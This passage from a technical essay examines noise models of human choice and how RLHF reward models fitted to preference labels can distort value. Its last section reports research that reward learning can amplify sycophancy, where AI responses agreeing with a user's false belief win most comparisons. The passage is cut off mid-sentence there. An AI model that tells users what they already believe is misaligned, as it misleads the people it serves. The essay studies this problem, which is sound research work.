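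Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people fail to notice. This can't be tested with the data, because every trial used the same kind of comparison and only the gap changed. In the drift-diffusion model, response times wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since both have a low drift rate.

How long people looked at each bar also predicted their choices. At a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step advantage. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

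### Faster choices without a larger gap

In the standard drift-diffusion model, only the difference between the options matters. People should take as long to choose between options worth 15 and 20 as between options worth 10,015 and 10,020. Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure*, tested this on 80 people with lotteries that paid $20, $5 or a snack. In half of the blocks, they raised the chance of $20 by 20 percentage points in both lotteries and lowered the chance of $5 by the same amount. If people maximize expected utility, this adds

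$$0.2\,\big(u(20) - u(5)\big)$$

to both options and leaves the gap unchanged, whatever their utility function is.

People chose faster when both lotteries were better, taking 3.71 seconds instead of 3.96. Adding $3 to the expected value of both lotteries shortened response times about as much as widening the gap between them by $1.08. An analyst who inferred the gap from response times would therefore wrongly conclude that it had widened.

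Steverson and colleagues explain the result by how delay reduces the value of a reward. If each second takes away a fixed amount, the best time to stop deliberating is the same for good and bad options. If each second instead takes away a percentage, people lose more by waiting when the reward is larger, so they should decide sooner and less carefully. The researchers did not find the extra errors that this implies. People gave the same answer all four times to 75% of the pairs in a block, with no significant difference between the better and worse lotteries. But by a rough calculation, thresholds low enough to explain the faster choices would reduce the 75% only to about 72%, which is close to the smallest change the experiment could have detected.

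Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, showed two groups of 30 people sets of four products and asked them to pick the best one in some blocks and the worst one in others. When the products were better overall, people were faster to pick the best but slower to pick the worst, and impatience for larger rewards doesn't explain that slowdown. The same reversal appeared in a follow-up experiment in which people received one of the products.

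Frömer and colleagues reproduced this with a model in which each option accumulates evidence and the options inhibit one another. The evidence for an option is how well it fits the instruction, so several strong candidates speed up the choice even if none is far ahead. The gap had a separate effect: a larger one made people faster and more consistent in both tasks, while overall value had no significant effect on consistency. This agrees with the earlier finding that people choose faster, but not reliably more accurately, between highly valued options.

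The effect also appears when the two options are equal. Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018), in *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, had 21 people compare the number of dots in pairs of clouds, some of which were equal. Unequal pairs don't suit this test because adding the same number of dots to both clouds makes them harder to tell apart, as Weber's law predicts. With equal pairs, people decided about 0.07 seconds faster when each cloud had 36 dots than when each had 12.

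Noise that grows with the number of dots could cause this, because a noisier total reaches a threshold sooner. The mean decision time for a tie is $B^2/\sigma^2$, so if the noise tripled when the number of dots tripled, the mean time would fall to a ninth, and the observed change looks far too small for that. Noise that grows more slowly than the number of dots could still explain the change, as could competition between options like that in Frömer and colleagues' model.

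### Identifying preferences without a noise model

All these inferences depend on a model of how people decide. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, proved that response times can show which option a person prefers even when the distribution of the noise is unknown.

Choice shares can't do this. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between \$1 for sure and a 5% chance of \$20. Their utility is a power of money, with an exponent that varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. They take the sure dollar 60% of the time, when the exponent is below 1. Yet the lottery has the higher utility on average, by 0.05, because it wins by a lot when it wins and loses by less when it loses. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise would conclude that the dollar is better. (The answer also depends on the scale. The sum of money that the person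 would find as good as the lottery averages only 88 cents, so in money the dollar *is* better.)

The theorem assumes that a choice is faster when the difference the person perceives on that occasion is larger, in either direction. Let $p_x$ be the share of occasions on which the person chooses $x$, and $F_x(t)$ the share of those choices made by time $t$, with $p_y$ and $F_y(t)$ defined in the same way for $y$. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

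$$p_x F_x(t) \ge p_y F_y(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In other words, by any given moment, the person is at least as likely to have chosen $x$ as $y$.

The proof is short. Let $D$ be the perceived difference in favor of $x$, which is the true gap plus noise that averages zero. Every time $t$ corresponds to some size of difference $v$, and the choices made by time $t$ are those in which $D$ was at least $v$ or at most $-v$. The condition therefore means that $P(D \ge v) \ge P(D \le -v)$ for every positive $v$. The average of $D$ is

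$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(D \ge v) - P(D \le -v)\big]\,dv,$$

which can't be negative if the condition holds. Since the noise averages zero, this is the true gap. The proof never uses the exact relation between time and perceived difference, only that larger differences lead to faster choices.

In the example with the sure dollar, the condition prevents the mistake. The fastest fifth of all choices would be for the lottery, so the dollar fails the test even though the person chooses it more often. The lottery also fails, because the condition must still hold after the last choice, when it requires $p_x \ge p_y$. When a person chooses one option more often, the test either favors that option or is inconclusive.

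Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the true preference always passes the test if the noise is symmetric, as in the logit, or if the choices come from a drift-diffusion model with fixed or falling thresholds. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report that just over 60% of the inconsistent choices in John Clithero's 2018 data reveal a preference under this test.

Benkert and colleagues also point out that the test requires decision time to depend on the perceived difference in the same way for both options. People might choose $x$ faster for another reason, such as because it is the default. If they choose it in half the time at the same strength of preference, we have to compare the choices of $x$ made by time $t/2$ with the choices of $y$ made by time $t$. An analyst who doesn't know how much faster people choose $x$ for such reasons has to require a larger margin.

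The test shows which option is better, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the difference, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair, though they still don't need to know that shape. They can then use response times to predict choices that nobody has observed. Suppose a person picks $y$ over $z$ 70% of the time and $x$ over $z$ 90% of the time. To predict how often they would pick $x$ over $y$, we first find the time by which half of all decisions between $y$ and $z$ have ended in $y$, say 2 seconds. Symmetric noise exceeds its average half the time, so in a choice that takes exactly 2 seconds, the perceived difference equals the true gap between $y$ and $z$. If 75% of all decisions between $x$ and $z$ have ended in $x$ by then, the perceived difference between $x$ and $z$ exceeds that gap 75% of the time. The person should therefore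 choose $x$ over $y$ 75% of the time.

A logit fitted to the two choice shares would predict 79%, so response times could show that the logistic curve is the wrong link function. But the method works only if response time relates to perceived difference in the same way for every pair. This assumption fails if people are more cautious with some pairs than others, or if they choose faster because both options are good. It also fails if some options take longer to read, since the extra reading time would be mistaken for a smaller perceived difference.

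## The noise model in reward learning and how well human labels fit it

Developers usually train reward models on choices alone, without response times, so the size of a learned reward gap depends on the noise model they assume.

### How labels become scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a labeler sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In the running example, someone asks who the South African president is. One AI model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa but adds that this may have changed. The person prefers the second answer.

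The developers then take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For each label they compute the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible.

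The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response already scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Each label pushes the gap between the two scores in favor of the preferred response, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite label. If the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, a label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. The forces balance when the predicted share of labels for A equals the observed share. Since most pairs have only one label, the forces have to balance across different pairs that the network represents in similar ways.

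Finally, the developers train the AI to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average score minus a penalty for changing too much. Here $\pi$ is the AI's distribution over responses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its distribution before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. Because the penalty has a fixed weight $\tau$, the sizes of the score gaps matter as well as their order.

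### What the loss takes for granted

The loss has no term for the labeler, the difficulty of the comparison or lapses. Using it means assuming that precision is 1 for every person, prompt and pair, and that nobody ever answers at random. It also means assuming that the probability of a label depends only on the difference between the two scores, and not on whether both responses are excellent or both are poor, or on which one the labeler read first.

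Experiments outside AI contradict several of these assumptions. Precision varied sixfold between people who compared tilted bars, and Tversky and Russo's inmates made twice as many errors on rectangles of different shapes. There are hints of an order effect in AI data too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected comparisons of AI responses and found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. (They note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.)

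Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write down a version in which noise differs between prompts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

As with any precision parameter, labels alone can't separate the noise scale $q$ from the size of the rewards. The HelpSteer2 training set also has few labels, with 6,766 comparisons on 6,765 prompts.

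### A 10% chance of a random answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early system that allowed for lapses. The researchers trained AI systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and indicated which they preferred, that both were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that people couldn't compare.

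They fitted the logit to these answers, but assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random:

$$P = 0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap}).$$

Their reason was that people have a constant probability of error, which doesn't shrink to zero when one clip is far better. Without a term for random answers, a single slip on an easy pair has a large effect. If the model puts one clip 10 points ahead and the person picks the other, the plain loss is 10, while the loss with that term is only 3.

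Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% rate of random answers rather than measuring it. They tested their method without some of its other parts, but they report no test without this one. The assumption changes the estimated gap between clips. A clip that wins 90% of the time is 2.2 points ahead in the plain model and 2.8 points ahead in the model with random answers. If it wins more than 95% of the time, the best-fitting gap in the model with random answers is infinite. The loss that Liu and colleagues describe as standard for language models has no term for random answers.

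### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They describe a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall and another of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

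Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

$$V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V$ is the most reward that someone could still collect from that point. Suppose every step on a grid costs 1 point until the player reaches a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both add up to −2, so a model based on sums predicts a coin flip. But *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) puts the regret of the wasted steps at 4, and that of the useful steps is zero. A logit on regret therefore predicts that people choose the useful steps 98% of the time.

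To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, with rewards described in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did. The participants had learned the rewards beforehand, and the researchers left out anyone who did badly on a comprehension test. The researchers suspect that people can judge by regret or by summed reward, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

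The two models agree on two complete answers to the same prompt if the conversation ends there, because both answers start and finish at the same point. The models can differ if the conversation continues. For example, a clarifying question may be worth little by itself but lead to a much better answer later. If labelers consider that later benefit and the model leaves it out, their choices will look like noise.

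### Do votes on chatbots fit a single score?

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing tested the Bradley-Terry model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The data contained 57,477 contests between 64 models, and 31% of the contests were ties. Xing dropped the ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

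If each model has a single score, the log odds that A beats C must equal the log odds that A beats B plus the log odds that B beats C. Xing split the observed log odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the vote-weighted sum of squares. In 2,000 simulations of voters who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, sampling noise produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and a share of 4.2% or more was rare ($p = 0.008$).

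Therefore, no set of scores fits the votes exactly, but the best-fitting set loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison. That is like predicting that a model will win 50% of votes when its true share is 53.4%. Some of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing's rough correction for it reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, or an error of about 2 percentage points.

The result depends partly on how one treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the evidence weakened to $p = 0.06$, and it was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. Pooling voters can also create cycles even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

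The close fit is also weak support for using the same noise model on individual responses. A language model that wins 75% of its votes against another might be slightly better on every prompt, or clearly better on half of them and equal on the rest. Its Arena score would be the same in both cases, but a reward model is supposed to distinguish them. A preference for long answers wouldn't show up as a misfit either, because it could raise the scores of models that write long answers.

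### Agreement and the strength of preference

Many data sets also record how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen response. This makes it possible to check whether labels are more predictable when the difference seems large. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, annotators compared two responses and rated the strength of their preference on four levels. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. On new comparisons of each kind, the matching model gave the preferred response the higher score this often:

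| Rated strength | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Meta reports that agreement between annotators also rises with the strength of the preference.

These figures include the reward model's mistakes as well as the labelers', so they understate how consistent people are. The strength ratings also reflect the gap each labeler perceived, including any error, because the same person gave the rating and the choice at the same moment. The table therefore can't be read as a psychometric curve, which would show accuracy against the true gap. Suppose every pair had a true gap of 1, and people perceived it with normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Those who perceived a difference of 2 would be right 98% of the time, and those who perceived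 a difference of 0.5 only 73% of the time. Accuracy would rise steeply with rated strength even though every pair was equally hard.

One way to avoid this problem is to take the strength of preference from some annotators and the choice from another. Khorasani and colleagues did so with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a data set of over 40,000 pairs of AI responses, each with three to five annotators. They compared one annotator's choice with those of the others in cases where the others all preferred the same response. The one annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong.

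But the 100% follows from how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. Annotators answered on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair of responses, the researchers kept the three answers closest together, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. If two annotators average 2 or more, a third who prefers the other response is at least 3 points away from one of them, so the pair of responses is dropped. The only disagreements that can remain are two answers of 1 with one of −1, or the reverse.

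This filter can make even meaningless answers look reliable. If three annotators picked numbers at random, they would all prefer the same response in 25% of pairs. Among the pairs that passed the filter, they would do so in 90%. (Random answers would also lead to the removal of 72% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, which used the same rule, it removed 10%, so those annotators were clearly not answering at random.)

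HelpSteer2 also reports agreement before cleaning, using a weighted kappa that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and that counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after the filter, and 0.878 after the researchers also removed pairs whose average answer rounded to zero. That last step removed every remaining pair in which annotators disagreed about which response was better, because 1, 1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to zero. The final labels therefore lack the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model uses to infer the size of a gap.

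In another data set, from *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples. If they all had the same preferences and made independent errors, each would be wrong about 11% of the time. If their preferences differed, they made fewer errors than that.

### Asking the same person twice

Comparing repeated labels from the same person removes the effect of differences in taste between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. An AI model had written one answer in each pair with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

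They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68%. The share was 74% when they had first called a response much better (34 of 46) and 59% when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29). With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the overall share runs from about 57% to 78%, and accounting for several answers coming from the same person would widen it.

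If every change was a reversal caused by independent errors, people chose the response they truly preferred 80% of the time. They were probably less noisy than that, because some changes may have been to a third option, that the two responses were about the same. The researchers had picked pairs in which the personal facts made a large difference, so these choices may be a poor guide to comparisons of factual or technical answers.

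### Labels without a preference behind them

All these calculations assume that the person has a stable preference and sometimes misreports it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels reflect no prior preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked about the same political issue months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In the PRISM data set, one annotator saw an AI reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. The annotator rated this same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

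Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same annotator gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges in PRISM. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They examined 44 of these 136 pairs in which the exchanges were identical, and judged that 25 (57%) reflected no real preference. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a view on the spot and could reasonably have given either rating. The 57% applies only to pairs selected for inconsistent ratings, not to labels in general.

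These were also ratings of single responses rather than choices between two, and someone can change how they use a 100-point scale without changing which response they prefer. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

If a person has no preference between two responses, their choices may split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model would correctly estimate a gap of zero. It is a bigger problem if something irrelevant decides their choices. In a second data set, one annotator gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100, but rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. If wording affects many people in the same way, collecting more labels won't average the effect out.

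Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, which they take as evidence that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. But ordinary noise could produce at least part of this difference, because the scale stops at 100. Random errors on very harmful prompts can only lower the ratings, and someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent.

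### What published noise rates measure

Some papers report a noise rate for whole data sets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give estimates that range from 1.4% to 48%:

| Data set | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
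| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These rates are the shares of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. They don't directly measure human error, because a high rate can mean that the labels are wrong or that the model is bad at predicting them. Pan and colleagues also treat each response separately, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one can look mislabeled.

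The 48% figure for SHP, which comes from online forums, can't be a rate of random errors. If 48% of the labels were reversed at random, no model could match more than 52% of them, but Meta's helpfulness model matched 80%.

### No independent scale of quality

All of these figures compare labels with other labels or with models trained on labels. None of the studies checks the labels against a measure of quality that doesn't depend on human judgment, as a ruler allows for judgments of line length, so they don't show how often people pick the worse of two AI responses.

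The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 before comparing the two, and the difference in ratings had a 0.90 correlation with the stated preference. But an annotator who misses a mistake in one response will get both the rating and the comparison wrong. Christiano and colleagues used games where the true reward was known, and found that a set of human labels often worked about as well as a 40% smaller set of error-free labels generated by a program. This doesn't give an error rate for the human labels, because how well the trained AI played also depended on when the labels arrived and on differences between labelers.

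Without such a scale, Khorasani and colleagues could not tell why strong preferences predicted more agreement in their data. The responses may have differed more in quality, or the annotators may have been less noisy, and the data contain neither the true quality gap nor the true noise level.

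## What a wrong noise model does to a learned reward

Nobody knows the true noise in preference labels, but we can assume a kind of noise and work out what scores the standard fit would produce. In the easiest case, the noise is logistic and constant in size, and each response's score is its value times the labelers' precision, plus a constant.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit gets as close to the true choice shares as one score per response allows. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with more weight on the pairs that people compare more often. If some set of scores reproduces every share, the fit finds it.

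Even when a reward model fits perfectly, its scores may not measure value. Suppose a strong AI model writes every preferred response and a weak model independently writes every rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, and that a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. A response that the strong model writes 20% of the time and the weak model 5% of the time scores ln 4, or about 1.4, however good it is.

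### Ratio noise turns value into its logarithm

The ratio rule is a logit on the logarithm of value, so the fitted score for a response of value $v$ is $k \ln v$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the rule's exponent.

These scores reproduce every choice share exactly, so neither more data nor a test of fit would reveal a problem. The problem appears when training averages the scores. With $k = 1$, a sure 10 scores ln 10, or 2.3. An even chance of 1 or 100 scores the same on average:

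$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100 = \ln 10.$$

Yet the expected values are 10 and 50.5. Changing $k$ multiplies both scores by the same number, so they stay tied. An AI trained on these scores would take a sure 11 over the gamble.

The same thing happens when training has to trade off one prompt against another. Raising one answer's value from 1 to 10 adds as much to the average score as raising another's from 10 to 100, although the second gain is ten times as large.

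The logarithm also changes how training shifts the AI's behavior on a single prompt. With the KL penalty of the previous section, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty. For a score of $k\ln v$, this factor is $v^{k/\tau}$. If $k$ equals $\tau$, training doubles the odds of a response worth 20 against one worth 10, but raises the odds of one worth 110 against one worth 100 by only 10%. If the scores were the values themselves, the odds would rise by the same factor in both pairs, because the values in each pair differ by 10.

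Whether this is a mistake depends on what the values stand for. If they are amounts of money or numbers of patients helped, the logarithm undervalues large gains. If the labelers really care equally about every doubling, the logarithm is the right scale.

### Noise that grows with the importance of the prompt

Suppose the better response is worth 1 more than the worse one on a trivial prompt, and 100 more on a grave prompt. If the noise is also 100 times larger on the grave prompt, people agree equally often on both. At 90% agreement, the fit assigns both pairs a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Switching to the better response on two trivial prompts would then raise an AI's learned reward by 4.4, while switching on one grave prompt would raise it by only 2.2, although the true gains are 2 and 100.

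This can happen even if noise doesn't grow. A fixed typo and a corrected drug dose could win equally often because both are easy to notice. If people make mistakes mainly when they miss a difference, how often they agree depends on how visible the difference is rather than how much it matters.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove that two rewards rank all possible AI models in the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. The constant can vary because the AI never chooses between prompts. The multiple must be the same for every prompt, but prompt-specific noise makes the fitted multiple vary. In the example with gaps of 1 and 100, the fit multiplies values by 2.2 on the trivial prompt and by 0.022 on the grave one.

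Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the best AI model from labels that show only which response is better. Their proof uses two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them. The proof assumes the labels have no noise. If noise were the same on every prompt, we could tell from error rates which gap was larger, so the case against using error rates this way rests on examples like the typo and the drug dose, not on the theorem.

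Such tradeoffs do seem to occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the AI on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the examples. (Some of these may simply have had wrong labels.)

If people instead take more care over important prompts, the fit exaggerates their importance. Doubling the precision on a pair with 90% agreement raises agreement to 98.8% and doubles the fitted gap, though the true gap hasn't changed.

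### Small changes near unanimity

A gap of ln 9 is at least easy to estimate. At higher levels of agreement, the estimate becomes unstable, because the slope of the log odds at a choice share $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

Raising agreement from 50% to 51% increases the estimated reward gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases the gap by 0.7. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 independent labels on the same pair if the true agreement rate is 73%, but about 2,500 if it is 99%.

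These errors also spread to other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which people prefer response A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. These shares imply that people choose A over B 67% of the time. Two reward models trained on these data differ slightly, for example because of randomness in training. One puts A ahead of C 99.99% of the time, and the other 98.01%. The first then predicts that people choose A over B 99.5% of the time, and the second 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

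Training does little to correct such deviations. If the true share is 99%, a model that predicts 98.01% underestimates the reward gap by 0.7, but its average loss on that pair is only 0.003 higher than a perfect model's.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that other link functions have the same weakness. For any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1, a change in one predicted share can produce an arbitrarily larger change in another when agreement is close enough to unanimous. For the Bradley-Terry model, they calculate that if all combinations of the two known shares were equally likely, a small change in one would change the share predicted from them by more than twice as much in 7% of cases and more than ten times as much in 0.3%. Preference data aren't spread so evenly, though, and the near-unanimous pairs may include the ones that matter most.

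### How difficulty can reverse a ranking

Ratio noise leaves the order of the scores correct, and so does noise that differs only between prompts, as long as one compares responses to the same prompt. Noise that differs between pairs can put the worse response on top. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing writes the log odds for a pair as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a labeler would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention paid to that pair, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, though not strictly derived from it.

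Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with values of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. B and C are easy to compare with each other, but A is hard to compare with either. The log odds of choosing the better response are $e$ for A over B, $e$ for A over C and $5e$ for B over C, where $e$ is a small positive number, so the majority chooses the better response in every pair.

For small $e$, the Bradley-Terry fit amounts to least squares on the log odds. Set the score of C to zero and call the other scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. If people compare every pair equally often, the fit minimizes

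$$(r_A - r_B - e)^2 + (r_A - e)^2 + (r_B - 5e)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A - r_B = 2e$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4e$, so $r_A = 8e/3$ and $r_B = 10e/3$, and the fit ranks B above A.

The order is the same when $e$ is 0.4, which is large enough to give realistic choice shares. Solving the exact equations gives scores of 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first response | Share predicted by the fit |
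|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

When people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total share of wins. B beats C so often that it wins 64% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%, so the fit ranks B above A.

In this example, $\beta$ is ten times higher for B and C than for A and C, but smaller differences in attention can also reverse the ranking. Tversky and Russo's inmates chose between rectangles of similar shape about 2.4 times as precisely as between rectangles of different shapes, judging by their log odds. If people compare B and C that much more precisely than they compare A with either one, the ranking reverses when B is ahead of C by a little more than twice as much as A is ahead of B. This could happen if B and C were similar long answers, one with an obvious mistake, and A were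 a short answer of a different kind.

A milder version of the problem appears in the lottery experiment by Alireza Soltani and colleagues. Students were roughly indifferent between a safer and a riskier lottery, but they chose a third lottery over the safer one more often than over the riskier one. If we assume an even split on the first pair and fit a single score per lottery to the choice shares, the riskier lottery scores 0.28 higher than the safer one. The safer lottery scores lower because the third lottery was an obviously better version of it.

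### The cycle condition

In the example with A, B and C, no set of scores can reproduce the log odds. Going around the three responses, A is ahead of B by $e$, B is ahead of C by $5e$, and C is behind A by $e$. These add up to

$$e + 5e - e = 5e,$$

but differences between scores always cancel around a loop. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if, and only if, they sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. When they don't, the fit has to spread the discrepancy over the pairs. Here it takes a third of $5e$ from each, which turns A's lead of $e$ over B into a deficit of $2e/3$.

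The pairs that developers choose for comparison affect how the fit divides the discrepancy, so the learned ranking depends on that choice as well as on what people prefer. If people compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first. Leaving out the correct labels for A against C would also fix the order, with scores of $6e$, $5e$ and 0.

The log odds can also pass this test when the scores are wrong. If attention $\beta$ is the same everywhere but people favor some responses for their format, the fitted score is $\beta$ times the value, plus a format bonus, and the log odds still sum to zero around every cycle. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.5, responses worth 2 and 1 should score 1 and 0.5, but a format bonus of 1 for the worse response raises its score to 1.5, above the better response's score of 1.

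Votes on chatbots in the Chatbot Arena data violate the condition only slightly. In most preference data for single responses, nobody can check the condition. HelpSteer2, for example, has about one comparison per prompt, so it contains practically no cycles to check.

### A small gap or a hidden large one

If 52% of people choose the first of two medical answers, the fit gives a gap of 0.08. This could be right, but the second answer could contain a wrong dose that few people check. With no defaults, a gap of 0.08 that people see at a precision of 1 produces the same labels as a gap of 8 at a precision of 0.01.

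More labels can't separate the two cases, and Xing points out that larger reward models and Bayesian methods can't either. A Bayesian method would give an answer, but its prior assumptions would determine how much it attributed to attention and how much to value.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative, even when the researcher knows how low it is. The information in one label about the value difference falls with the square of the precision, $\beta$. Suppose two responses differ in value by 1, and the researcher wants at most a 5% chance of error in telling which is better. Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed is 4 at a precision of 1 and 325 at a precision of 0.1.

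The noise model affects the choice of which questions to ask. Labels on close pairs are nearly worthless if people split evenly because they can't see the difference. Under the standard model, however, collecting more of these labels seems sensible, because a label is most informative when people split evenly.

### Averages over people and responses

Some distortions affect average scores rather than individual pairs. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies labels from people who disagree. Suppose 70% of people value a response 1 point more than the alternative and 30% value it 10 points less. The average difference is −2.3, but 51% of labels favor the response, so the fitted reward scores it 0.05 higher. If the minority's loss were 1,000 points instead of 10, the labels would hardly change, because the minority already picks the alternative almost every time.

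Aouad and colleagues prove a more general version for scores that are linear in the responses' features, when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The fit then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over their choices. Someone who splits 60–40 on every pair has a weight of 0.24, and someone who splits 99–1 has a weight of about 0.01. As a person's preferences get very strong, their weight falls in inverse proportion to that strength, so their total influence levels off instead of vanishing. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit.

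Rare, heavy losses have nearly the opposite effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that responses that agree with a user's false belief can win most comparisons with responses that correct it and still have a lower average score, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right.

For example, suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score relative to the corrections is

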